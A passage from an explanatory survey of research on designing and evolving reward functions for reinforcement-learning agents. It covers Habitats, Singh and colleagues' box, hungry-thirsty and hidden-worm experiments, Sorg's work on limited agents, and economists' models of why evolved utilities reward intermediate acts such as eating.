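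The Planner also receives two summary figures. Habitats first rescales each column so that the lowest-scoring trained policy gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Specialist quality is the average of each policy's score on its own reward, here (1 + 1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.97. Behavioural diversity is the average cosine distance between the policies' rows, here about 0.63. This distance is 0 for two rows with the same proportions and 1 for two rows that have no high scores in common. If quality is high but diversity is low, the Planner is instructed to propose more radical changes.

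Testing all the pairs takes many steps when the population is large. For the simulated robots, training a policy takes 100,000 steps, and testing one policy on one reward takes up to 10,000. Ten policies make 100 pairs, so testing them takes up to a million steps, as many as training all ten policies. Doubling the population doubles the number of training steps but quadruples the number of test steps.

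This procedure leaves out the designer's task, because it neither trains nor scores agents on the environment's own reward. In the optimal reward problem, F stays the same in every generation, so a reward that scores 12 is better than one that scores 10 regardless of when each appeared. In Habitats, whether a reward survives depends on which other policies are in the population. The crawling reward would have survived if the running policy had not been there. A reward for standing still could also survive if random actions kept the robot moving and no other policy stood still as reliably. The rule favours rewards, useful or not, that an agent can learn from in the time allowed and that call for something the rest of the population does less well.

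There is no designer's reward here, so the guarantee that the optimal reward does at least as well as the designer's doesn't apply. Without a fitness function, there is also no distinction between the designer's goal and a secondary goal. Human preferences still influence the search, because the Mutator is prompted to ignore winning and to write simple rewards that lead to "interesting and diverse behaviors".

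Bolouri and colleagues tried Habitats on a card table with no rules and on three simulated robots. They compared it with two simpler methods that used the same training and survival rule. Independent Generation writes each new reward from scratch, and Direct Mutation rewrites surviving rewards without a Planner. These are the averages for the final populations over all four environments:

| Method | Specialist quality | Behavioural diversity |
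|---|---|---|
| Independent Generation | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 |

Direct Mutation had the highest specialist quality when averaged over all generations instead of only the last one, at 0.84 against 0.78 for Habitats. Habitats had a clearer advantage in diversity, with the most diverse final population in every environment. But there were only three runs per environment, and their results varied a good deal. Each method's diversity was also measured with the rewards that method had produced, so the figures do not share a common scale.

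The choice of language model also affected the results. On the card table, Bolouri and colleagues got a diversity of about 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, 62 per cent more than with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model in their main experiments. That implies a diversity of about 0.49 for 3.5 Flash, but it had reached 0.67 on the same table in the main experiments, so chance may account for some of the difference. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than 3.5 Flash.

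Bolouri and colleagues made a fairer comparison on ten card tasks that they had fixed beforehand and kept out of the search. For each method, they froze 15 evolved policies and trained a new agent to choose among them at every step. They compared this agent with one that learned each task from scratch over 20,000 games, counting a tie as half a win. After 10,000 games, the win rate was 0.62 for agents with Habitats policies, 0.53 for Direct Mutation and 0.47 for Independent Generation.

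Habitats did only slightly better than Direct Mutation. Judged by average score after 10,000 games, agents with Habitats policies beat the scratch agent on three tasks, tied on five and lost on two. Agents with Direct Mutation policies beat it on the same three, tied on four and lost on three. The two methods' results differ only on the task of collecting three matching cards, where Habitats scored 10.00 and Direct Mutation scored 9.61. The comparison also leaves out the computation needed to evolve the policies, which is worthwhile only if later agents can reuse them on enough tasks.

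## Experiments in small worlds: opening boxes, drinking and exploring

In two of the experiments that began this line of research, Singh and colleagues tried every reward function on a long list. In a third, added in 2010, the reward function had only two weights, so they sampled pairs of weights, more finely where the results warranted it. None of these experiments used a genetic algorithm, and evolution came in only through the use of fitness to compare reward functions. Barto and colleagues later credited Niekum's group with doing such searches "in a more sophisticated manner", by genetic programming. Trying every reward function had the advantage of keeping the functions short, at seven numbers or fewer, so a reader can easily see what the winning ones reward.

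### Food in boxes

The first world is the six-by-six grid with four rooms. Moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was. Two boxes stay in two of the four corners for the agent's whole life, and the six possible arrangements are equally likely.

The agent can move, open a box or eat. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then fully open, and by then the food has escaped. The agent must therefore eat on the step right after it opens the box. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, and once closed it contains food again. The agent is satiated for one step after eating and hungry at all other times. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats food.

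The agent is a Q-learner. It senses its position, its hunger, the state of both boxes at any distance, and whether there is food in its own square. The reward function uses only hunger and the state of the boxes, which gives seven possible situations. An agent that has just eaten is at an open box, so the other box is either open or closed. A hungry agent can face five combinations, because it opens the boxes one at a time and so they can't both be half-open. Each reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the seven situations. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, using earlier runs in the same world to choose which values to try.

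They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, an agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can gain fitness in that half, whatever its reward.

For each condition, they report the best reward function overall and the best "fitness-based" one. A fitness-based reward function gives the agent one reward when it is satiated and a lower one when it is hungry, and ignores the boxes.

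| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best fitness-based | Step: best | Step: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
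| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward gives 0.7 for a meal if the other box is still open and only 0.3 if it is closed. To get the larger amount, the agent must open one box, walk to the other and eat there before the first one closes. Opening a box earns 0.2 or 0.1, one step before any food. Opening boxes does not itself count toward fitness, so it is a secondary goal. The other three rows are small penalties for hungry steps on which the agent opens nothing. The largest, −0.05, applies when one box is open and the other is closed, which is when the agent should be walking to the closed one. That may explain the size of the penalty, although a single winning list is weak evidence about any one entry.

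The best reward in the step condition contains no positive number for opening a box. A hungry agent gets −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box only reduces the penalty by 0.04 for one step. That is still enough to teach the agent, because Q-learning compares the values of actions with each other, not with zero.

### Ten thousand steps with empty boxes

During the first half of a life in the step condition, the agent never eats, so only the five rows for a hungry agent apply. With the best fitness-based reward, the agent gets −0.01 at every step no matter what it does. All behaviour therefore has the same discounted return, −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1, so the agent can learn nothing from its reward.

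With the best reward, an agent that never opens a box has a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. An agent that opens one every tenth step has a return of about −4.6. Nothing else the agent does affects its reward. Through Q-learning, the agent therefore learns the way to the two corners, and it spends thousands of steps going from box to box and opening them, although they are empty. Singh and colleagues call this play and compare the condition to an extreme form of childhood.

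By step 10,000, the agent has learned through play how to reach and open both boxes in its particular world, so it only has to learn that eating at a half-open box now brings a large reward. Singh and colleagues report that its fitness grows at an almost constant rate from this point. The agent with the fitness-based reward eats slowly at first and then faster, because it still has to learn that opening a box leads to food.

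The search scored agents over their whole lives, and those that had practised on empty boxes ate more in the second half. The agents needed no foresight to practise, and they had no information that food was coming.

The rewards also lead to different habits once there is food. Agents with the best reward run back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly stay near one arbitrary box and wait for it to close. Running is better on average because an open box takes a mean of ten steps to close, and the trip between boxes is usually shorter. In four of the six arrangements, the boxes are in neighbouring corners, five squares apart ignoring walls. In the other two, they are in opposite corners, at least ten squares apart, so waiting may be just as good there.

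Singh and colleagues experimented with the closing probability and chose 0.1 so that an agent would do better by moving between the boxes. They also found reward functions that led agents to keep both boxes open for even more of their lives than the winning reward function did. Those agents ate less because they went on to the next box without taking the food from the one they had just opened.

### Optimistic starting values

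Part of the winning rewards' advantage is unrelated to boxes. Every entry in the agent's Q-table starts within 0.001 of zero. If a hungry step brings a reward of 0, an action that hasn't led to any reward keeps an entry close to zero, like an action the agent has never tried. The agent therefore has little reason to switch actions, and apart from occasional random moves, it tends to follow the small preferences it started with.

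Now suppose each hungry step gives a reward of −0.01 and the step size is 0.1. The first try of an action moves its entry from 0 to 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × [−0.01 + 0.99 × 0] = −0.001, and further tries lower it more. Soon the untried actions have the highest entries, so the agent tries them one after another, without any bonus for exploring. Researchers call such starting values optimistic because they are higher than the returns the agent will get while it is hungry.

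Sorg gives the size of the effect. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step changes every discounted return by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and c = −0.01, all returns fall by 1. An agent with these lowered rewards and a table that starts at 0 explores just like an agent with the original rewards and a table that starts at 1. A designer could therefore get the same benefit by changing the table's starting values instead of the reward, without giving the agent a new goal.

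For this reason the experiments use two baselines. A "simple" fitness-based reward gives a positive number for being satiated and exactly 0 for being hungry, so it can't make the starting values optimistic. The wider class of fitness-based rewards can use any two numbers, as long as being satiated gets the higher one. In both conditions, the best reward in this wider class gives a small negative number for being hungry.

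In the world with boxes, the best reward beats the best simple one by a large margin. Singh and colleagues presume that this is because the starting values are not optimistic under the simple reward, so part of the gain does not come from rewarding the agent for opening boxes. The best reward also beats the best fitness-based one. This comparison is more informative because both rewards could use negative numbers. The remaining difference has to come from the best reward's dependence on the boxes, which is the only thing the fitness-based rewards lack.

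Sorg's comparison in the world with worms and fish corrected only for a constant. He notes that this is just one of the ways to rewrite a reward without changing the designer's preferences. The wider baseline in the boxes experiment is more thorough because it can also change the gap between the rewards for being satiated and being hungry.

The effect of optimistic starting values also fades, because each visit corrects an entry in the table. Once the agent has tried everything often enough, the table no longer depends on those values, whereas the reward for a half-open box stays the same throughout the agent's life.

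### Drinking when only food counts

The second experiment introduced the hungry–thirsty world, in which an agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Food that never runs out is in one corner of the grid and water is in another, which gives twelve possible arrangements. After the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. Eating removes hunger for only one step. Fitness is the number of steps without hunger in a life of 75,000 steps, so drinking doesn't add to it directly.

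Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each with one number for every combination of hunger and thirst, and found this one best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The secondary goal is in the upper row. A hungry agent loses 0.05 for each step it is thirsty and 0.01 for each step it isn't. Singh and colleagues call the difference of 0.04 the thirst penalty. It makes drinking worthwhile on the step when the thirst ends. With a fitness-based reward, drinking becomes attractive only after the value of a meal has spread backwards through the agent's value table, along the whole route from the food to the water.

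The lower row gives twice as much reward for being thirsty after a meal as for not being thirsty. But an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, so it is thirsty after a meal only if thirst returns on that same step. This has a probability of 0.1, and the agent can't influence it. The 1.0 therefore only raises the average reward for a meal from 0.5 to 0.55, which shows that a number returned by the search need not reflect a preference. Singh and colleagues disregard the row when they calculate the thirst penalty because the agent is so rarely not hungry.

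To find out how much the thirst penalty matters, Singh and colleagues grouped the reward functions by penalty and took the highest fitness in each group. Some penalties were negative, which favours being thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one had a positive penalty. Fitness was highest at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties around that value did better than ignoring thirst.

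Some reward functions with stronger thirst penalties kept their agents free of thirst for far more of their lives than the best one did, but these agents didn't eat often enough. The penalty for walking back to the water thirsty may explain why. Suppose the food is five squares from the water and the agent eats until it gets thirsty, then walks back. With a penalty of 0.04, that walk earns it 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 less reward than the same walk without thirst. With a penalty of 0.4, the difference is 2, as much as the reward for four meals at 0.5 each. An agent that has not yet learned how much it can eat on one trip may therefore get more of its own reward by staying beside the water.

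The simple fitness-based reward did very poorly in this world, presumably again because it can't produce optimistic starting values. Singh and colleagues report that the differences between the types of reward across the tested lives were statistically significant (paired t tests, p < 10⁻⁵ for all comparisons).

Singh and colleagues also show the policy that one agent learned when its food and water were in two adjoining rooms. The agent goes up and down the corridor between them and leaves it only when it makes a random move. In the rest of those two rooms, its policy is right in all but three squares. In the other two rooms, which it rarely visits, the policy is mostly random.

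Other researchers have also used the hungry–thirsty world as a small test of reward design. *LiveTune* (2023), which presents a tool for adjusting a program's parameters while it runs, uses a version in which fitness is the number of steps, out of 200, that the agent spends not hungry. It describes it as nontrivial to write a reward that properly reflects the aim of avoiding hunger, even though the best behaviour is simply to go to the water when thirsty and to the food otherwise.

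### Looking for a hidden worm

The third experiment uses a different kind of learner and a different world. The agent, a bird, lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors separated by walls. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm unless it is in the same square, and keeps no record of which ends it has already checked. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

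This agent builds a model of the world instead of using Q-learning. It counts what has followed each of its actions and uses the proportions as probabilities. If it has moved right from some square four times and met a worm once, its model gives that move a 1/4 probability of meeting a worm. For an action it has never tried, the model assumes that nothing changes. At every step the agent works out the best plan under its current model and follows it, acting at random only to break ties. All fitness-based rewards lead this agent to the same policy, so its starting values don't affect the result, and Singh and colleagues need only one such baseline, the designer's reward.

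The reward function is

r = β_F · φ_F + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where φ_F is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an immediate repeat. It is 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. Multiplying the two weights, β_F for eating and β_c for actions not taken recently, by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, so Singh and colleagues only needed to sample points on a circle of radius 1. They tested the pair (0, 0), which makes the bird act at random, separately.

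Sorg and colleagues ran the same world for 200,000 steps with the same weights. They also tested a bird with a better model that keeps track of which ends the bird has checked since its last meal and uses this to plan. The table shows their results converted to worms per 10,000 steps.

| Agent | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per 10,000 steps in long runs |
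|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 1.086 | 0.086 |
| Random action | 0 | 0 | 60.51 | 60 |
| Best reward | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 | 745 |
| Better model | – | – | – | 1,153 |

The bird with the designer's reward eats about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that acts at random, because its model leads it to keep returning to one corridor. At first the bird has no experience of food, so all plans look equally good and it wanders until it finds a worm and eats it. Its model then predicts a worm at the end of that corridor. The bird goes back and finds nothing, so the estimated probability falls to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, but it never reaches zero. The model predicts no food at the ends where the bird has never found any, so the best plan is always to try the same corridor again. The bird therefore goes back and forth between two squares, which prevents a new worm from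 appearing, because one can appear there only after the bird has eaten a worm somewhere else. Even in a life twenty times as long, 200,000 steps, it eats only 1.7 worms on average.

Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. With the best reward it still does, but the bird no longer gets stuck. Going back and forth between two squares repeats each move every second step, which earns 0.989 × 0.5, or about 0.49 per step. A tour of all three corridors takes sixteen steps, so each move is sixteen steps old when the bird repeats it, which earns about 0.93 per step. The reward for touring is much larger than anything the bird could expect from the imagined worm, since even a real meal adds only 0.147.

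The weights in this reward mostly favor actions the bird has not taken recently, even though fitness counts only worms. Such an action brings up to 0.989, nearly seven times as much as a meal. The weight on eating still has to be positive, because otherwise the bird would eat a worm in front of it only if it had not taken the action of eating for a while.

### How large is the gain from exploring?

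The best reward brings 376 times as many worms as the designer's reward, mostly because the designer's reward does so badly. It brings a little under seven times as many as random action, which needs no learning. Singh and colleagues also don't report results for a bird that has the designer's reward and takes an occasional random step, as their Q-learning agents did. Such a bird might have escaped from the loop often enough to get many more worms than one.

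The most informative comparison is with the bird that has the better model, which eats a worm every 8.7 steps. An agent that always walks to the nearest unchecked end averages the same, so this is probably close to the best that any agent can do without seeing the worm. The bird with the best reward needs 13.4 steps per worm. It reaches 65 per cent of the better bird's rate with a much simpler model, but correcting the model helps more than correcting the reward. Sorg and colleagues' tests of planning depth also showed that the designer's reward is already optimal for a bird that can see the worm and plan far enough ahead. The goal of doing something new helps here only because the bird can neither see the food nor remember where it has looked.

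The result looks solid. Sorg and colleagues used new lives for the long runs, so the advantage of these weights can't be due to luck in the search. With the best reward, birds ate 745 worms per 10,000 steps in the long runs, compared with 409 in lives of 10,000 steps. A young bird has to build its model first, which may explain some of the difference.

Individual lives probably vary a good deal. Singh and colleagues report a mean of 1.086 ± 0.037 and call the margin a standard deviation. It can't be one, because whole numbers with an average of 1.086 have a standard deviation of at least 0.28. The margins are more likely standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average over 200 lives. If so, the margin of ± 13.685 for the best reward corresponds to a standard deviation of about 190 worms from one life to another.

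### Goals from a list

Each of the three secondary goals corresponds to a feature that the experimenters had put into the reward function, so Singh and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that rewards for play and exploration emerge from the search. The experimenters included the state of the boxes, as Singh and colleagues explain, so that a reward function could encourage playing with them. For the bird, they first asked what reward would produce systematic and persistent exploration, and then added a possible bonus for actions not taken recently. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had used a similar bonus for the same purpose in 1990. Sorg and colleagues say that intuition guided the choice.

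The search could find only goals based on the variables that the experimenters included in the reward function. If the reward function in the second world had depended on hunger alone, the search could not have found a reward for drinking, however useful it would have been. The worlds also favoured the goals that were available, because thirst blocks eating in one and the boxes in another close at a rate chosen to make running between them worthwhile.

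The search set the sign and size of each reward. It could have set the reward for opening boxes to zero or made it a punishment. The 3,240 reward functions for hunger and thirst included some that favoured thirst and some that ignored it, and all of these did worse than the best one. Few people would have guessed that the best thirst penalty was 0.04, or that 0.4 would be too much. So the experiments are good evidence that rewarding something other than fitness can raise fitness, but much weaker evidence that a search would find such goals unaided.

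Later work in the hungry–thirsty world only partly answers the objection. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes a method that learns an added reward while the agent trains. In this version, the designer's reward is 1 for eating and nothing for drinking. After four million steps of training, the learned reward gave drinking the same weight as eating, so a second method had produced the same secondary goal. But the method attaches its rewards to events, and the experimenters had listed eating and drinking as the events. It is hard to tell whether the equal weighting conflicts with the finding that a strong thirst penalty leaves agents underfed, because a reward for each drink differs from a penalty for each thirsty step, and the learning agents also differ.

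Because of Niekum's distractors, the search had to separate useful inputs from useless ones. But hunger and thirst were still among the inputs, so the search did not have to discover that an agent could sense thirst.

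## Why rewarding something else can raise fitness

In the small worlds, agents ate more when their reward also paid for opening boxes, drinking or doing something they had not done lately. It isn't obvious why this should work. Sorg points out that an agent that is bad at maximising the designer's reward will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. But some rewards are easier for a given agent to earn than others, and an easy one may lead it to the hard one. The argument has three premises:

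1. The agent is limited, so with the designer's reward alone it falls short of the best possible fitness.
2. Some activity regularly comes before gains in fitness, across the environments the agent may face.
3. The agent cannot discover this cheaply within one life.

If all three hold, a reward for the activity itself can raise average fitness, because the agent no longer has to learn that the activity is worthwhile. The reward will not always raise fitness, because the agent also spends time on the activity.

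### Food at the end of a corridor

A small example shows how the gain compares with the cost. An agent starts life at the closed end of a corridor, and food lies 10 steps away. Suppose its reward pays only for meals. Nothing it does before the first meal earns anything, so it steps back and forth at random, except at the closed end, where it can only step forward. Let m(k) be the average number of steps it still needs when it is k steps down the corridor. Then m(10) = 0, m(0) = 1 + m(1), and in between

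m(k) = 1 + ½ · m(k − 1) + ½ · m(k + 1)

The solution is m(k) = 100 − k², so the agent needs 100 steps on average from the start. An explorer, which also gets a bonus for entering squares it has not visited recently, walks straight down the corridor and needs 10 steps.

After the first meal, both agents know where the food is. Each further meal takes 20 steps, because the food returns only once the agent has been back to the closed end. The explorer still likes its bonus, though, and loses 10 per cent of its time to exploring. If every search took exactly the average time, the number of meals in a life of L steps would be

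meals only: 1 + (L − 100)/20

with the bonus: 1 + 0.9 · (L − 10)/20

| Length of life in steps | Meals, reward for meals only | Meals, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11 | 14 |
| 910 | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| 2,000 | 96 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 496 | 451 |

The bonus raises fitness in lives shorter than 910 steps and lowers it in longer ones, because it saves the agent 90 steps once but then takes a tenth of its remaining time. Individual search times vary widely around the average, but this hardly changes the break-even point because almost every random walker has found the food by step 910. In a corridor twice as long, the random search takes 400 steps and the direct walk 20, so the bonus raises fitness in lives of up to 3,820 steps.

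An outer search comparing these two rewards would therefore keep the bonus if lives lasted 300 steps and drop it if they lasted 10,000. A bonus that stopped after the first meal would do better than either reward in any life longer than 10 steps.

Sorg's world with worms and fish shows a different pattern, because he searched for a new reward for each length of lifetime. The optimal reward's advantage over the designer's levelled off in long lives and did not turn into a loss. This steady gap suggests that older agents did about equally well per step with either reward, and that those with the optimal reward had started fishing sooner.

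### What happens without each premise

Suppose the agent starts with a map of the corridor and can plan a route. The designer's reward alone is then enough for it to walk to the food in 10 steps, and adding the bonus only wastes a tenth of its time. More generally, no reward can improve on the designer's for an agent without limits, because that agent already finds the best behaviour with the designer's reward.

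Now suppose the activity is unreliable. In half of all worlds the food is down the corridor, and in the other half it is right beside the newborn agent, though later meals still take 20 steps each. Over a life of 500 steps, an agent with the bonus eats about 2 more meals in the first kind of world and 2.5 fewer in the second than an agent rewarded for meals alone, so rewarding meals alone is better on average.

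Finally, suppose learning is fast, and an agent with the designer's reward finds the food in 11 steps instead of 100. The bonus then saves only one step, and it raises fitness only in lives shorter than 20 steps. After that, the agent's value function has the same effect without the bonus.

### Limits that a reward can make up for

Sorg and colleagues tested the explanation on several kinds of limitation, of which they varied planning depth most fully. The extra reward helped only when the agent could plan ahead but not far enough to foresee every meal. At these intermediate depths, a bird too far from the worm finds every plan equally worthless and moves at random, much like the agent in the corridor. A reward for actions it has not taken recently makes it search systematically until the worm comes within range. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limitations, with the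 extra reward helping most at intermediate levels.

In two further worlds, the agent's model of its surroundings was wrong in one place. In the Dark Room, a worm appears in one of two corners, and the short way between them leads through an unlit room of two squares that the agent can't tell apart. With the designer's reward, the agent keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In Windy World, a fan blows away from the worm, and 95 per cent of the agent's moves on the fan's square fail. The agent's model assumes that the worm's position doesn't affect the agent's movement, so the agent tries to push through when walking round would be quicker.

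The reward in both worlds had three weighted terms. The first rewarded eating, and the second rewarded actions the agent had rarely tried, so that it would build a model. The third depended on how badly the model had recently predicted what happened at a given location. Moves failed at random one time in ten everywhere, but errors from chance average out near zero when the model has the right probabilities. Prediction errors in the dark room don't average out this way. The best reward for the Dark Room had weights of 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on rarely tried actions and −0.963 on prediction error, so the agent lost reward for going where its model predicted badly. Sorg compares this to anxiety.

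The results below are averages from runs of 200,000 steps, converted to worms per 10,000 steps.

| Agent's reward | Dark Room | Windy World |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 44 | 18 |
| Designer's reward | 138 | 335 |
| Best reward found for the Dark Room | 895 | 782 |
| Best reward found for Windy World | 896 | 806 |
| Best behaviour that avoids the trouble spot | 903 | 826 |

Each reward worked nearly as well in the world where the search had not tested it. This fits the idea that the reward corrects a fault the agent has in both worlds and depends little on their layout. The evidence is limited, however. Sorg and colleagues call it small and preliminary, and they designed both the worlds and the error term with this fault in mind.

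More experience would not help this agent, because its model cannot represent what goes wrong. The penalty for prediction error therefore stays as useful late in life as it was early on, whereas the corridor bonus stops being useful after the first meal. Sorg and colleagues similarly note that it can be best for the birds to keep exploring forever.

Sorg and colleagues also used Acrobot, a standard task they had not built themselves. A two-part arm hangs from a fixed joint, with a motor only at the elbow, and has to swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward is −1 for every step until it succeeds. The agent was a Q-learner that grouped similar positions and speeds together, and they varied how finely it did so. The best reward was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1. It helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the agent could not use information about height. The advantage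 remained at the fine end, but a finer resolution also gives the agent more to learn, so it doesn't simply remove the limitation. Planning depth is the only limitation they lifted step by step until the agent no longer needed the extra reward.

### Why eating is pleasant

Economists have asked the same question about people. If natural selection favours leaving descendants, why do people enjoy eating itself, instead of valuing food only as a means to having descendants? *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) argues that selection can adjust tastes far more easily than knowledge. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection will favour the taste that leads to the most descendants, however complicated the reasons. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health would take a much longer process of trial and error.

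In their model, utility plays the part of the agent's reward. An animal gets one chance to eat, at some risk. It survives to breed with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It receives a rough signal about each probability and uses one rule to turn any signal into an estimate. The true advantage of eating is Δ = p − q, and δ is the animal's estimate of it. The animal gets a utility of 1 from breeding and a utility of y from the act of eating, so it eats when y + δ is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels show that fitness is highest when

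𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average. If the options are already equal on average when the animal judges them equal, the best y is zero and it needs no pleasure in eating.

In one example, p can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the animal perceives it exactly. The other probability, q, is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about it is just noise between 0 and 1. An animal that trusts both signals and gets no utility from eating will eat whenever p is higher than the noise, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of breeding. When the two signals are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating would give a chance of breeding 1/6 higher on average than not eating. The best value for y, the utility from eating, is 1/3. It raises the chance of breeding to about 52.5 per cent, compared with 55.6 per cent for an animal that knows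 q.

The best utility for an act therefore depends on the mistakes the animal makes in close decisions, and doesn't measure how valuable the act is. Samuelson and Swinkels note that courtship needs no utility of its own in an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it. They also consider the case where the expected true advantage of an act is a + b · δ, where δ is the animal's estimate and b measures how informative that estimate is. The best utility y is then a/b. With a = 0.2, it is 0.4 when b is 0.5, but 2 when b is 0.1. A utility of 2 for eating is more than breeding brings, so the animal eats whatever it believes about the consequences. Their example is blinking, which people can hold off on purpose, but only for a few seconds, and people are unlikely ever to have good evidence that holding off longer would be wise.

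If the animal misjudges some situations more than others, the best utility can depend even on options it turns down. A hunter learns quickly where the game is this year, so his feeling that today's hunt is too dangerous is worth trusting. Many good years in a row are weak evidence about whether a famine is coming, so his feeling that he doesn't need to eat the steak already on the table is less reliable. A single fixed liking for steak can't suit both decisions, but a moderate liking combined with discomfort at leaving a steak uneaten when it is within reach suits both better. Samuelson and Swinkels use this to explain temptation.

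*The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) applies similar reasoning to the psychological finding that people routinely choose as if the results will please them more than they do. In the paper's model, utility usefully adjusts to a person's past experience, but people who foresee the adjustment may make worse choices over time. A gap between the utility that guides their choices and the utility they then experience reduces this problem.

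In 2001 the economist Arthur Robson gave another reason for rewarding intermediate acts, which Samuelson and Swinkels summarise. People have to learn from experience which foods are best where they live, and births are too rare to learn from. Suppose one diet raises the chance that a pregnancy succeeds from 50 to 60 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, it would take nearly 400 pregnancies on each diet to detect the difference reliably. A liking for certain nutrients provides feedback at every meal, even when the foods are new.

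Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, work out how strong such a liking should be. They picture natural selection as a designer with information s, gathered over many generations, and the individual as someone with local information t. Fitness is highest when the individual's action x matches the true state of the world, and falls with the square of the distance from it. If s and t are independent estimates of that state, and the individual has no other information, one of the best utility functions is

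utility = fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] · (x − s)²

Here λ is the share of the total precision that comes from s, where precision is one divided by the variance. Let s be 10 and t be 20. An individual who cares only about fitness chooses 20. If both estimates are equally precise, λ is 0.5, and the added term moves the choice to 15. If s is four times as precise, λ is 0.8 and the choice is 12. Someone who knew both numbers would make the same choices, although the individual never learns s. When s carries no information, the added term disappears, leaving only fitness.

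Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. The hiker seldom has a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so an inborn fear can be enough to guide the decision. Crossing a river often makes sense, for reasons that depend on things only the hiker can see.

The models show that rewards for intermediate acts would be best if inherited information could shape tastes but not beliefs, but none of this is direct evidence about how human tastes evolved. Rayo and Robson dismiss inherited beliefs as unrealistic without deriving this from anything more basic. They also say that other arrangements could in principle lead to the same choices, and that humans may have this one by historical accident.

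### Would a better learner need the extra reward?

One objection is that each of these rewards makes up for a fault that a designer could repair instead. A bird that plans eight steps ahead gains nothing from a bonus for exploring. In the world with the hidden worm, a better model of the world helped more than a better reward. Sorg accepts the general point and says reward design helps less as designers get more capable agents to choose from.

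Samuelson and Swinkels answer the objection within their model. An animal that gets no utility from eating will eat whenever the signal in favour of eating is the stronger of the two it receives. A better rule for turning signals into estimates doesn't change this, as long as the same rule applies to both signals and stronger signals give higher estimates. In the example with noise, every such rule leaves the animal breeding in 50 per cent of cases. An animal that knew to ignore the noisy signal would do better and would need no pleasure in eating, but it would have to be born with the right knowledge for each kind of decision it might face. So the objection succeeds against their model only if the better learner also has better inborn knowledge.

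Some of that knowledge is impossible to learn safely. Sorg gives the example of fear of snakes, since someone who tests whether a snake is venomous may die from the bite. A faster learning algorithm helps little in such cases, because the first mistake the agent could learn from kills it.

Even where a better learner is possible in principle, it may need too much computation. The ideal is a Bayes-optimal learner, which starts with a probability for every world it might be in and weighs each action partly by what it would learn from it, but this calculation is generally far too large to carry out. Sorg uses an agent that needs much less computation because it plans as if it were in a single averaged world, and so overlooks the value of information. On its own this agent does poorly, but with an added reward for actions whose results are still uncertain, it provably explores efficiently. J.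 Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had earlier used a bonus for each action that shrinks every time the agent tries it. Both bonuses fade as the agent learns, which avoids the permanent loss in the corridor.

The computation involved is easier to see in planning. The bird has five actions, so a planner that tries every sequence has to check 25 times as many to look two steps further ahead. At some depths, the extra reward helped at least as much as those two steps did, though the outer search also needed computation to find it. More thinking has drawbacks for animals too. Samuelson and Swinkels mention the energy the human brain uses, the danger that infants' large heads add to childbirth, and the long childhood that follows.

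Zheng, Oh and Singh assume in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* that all reinforcement-learning agents are limited in practice by computation, by what they can represent or by how much data they get. It is hard to think of an exception outside very small worlds. But a particular evolved term can stop being useful when the learner improves. If a better learner found the food in the corridor in 50 steps instead of 100, the break-even point would fall from 910 steps to 410. The bonus would still raise fitness in a life of 300 steps, but would now lower it in a life of 600. A designer who improves the learner therefore has reason to run the outer search again.

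## When an evolved reward amounts to a separate goal

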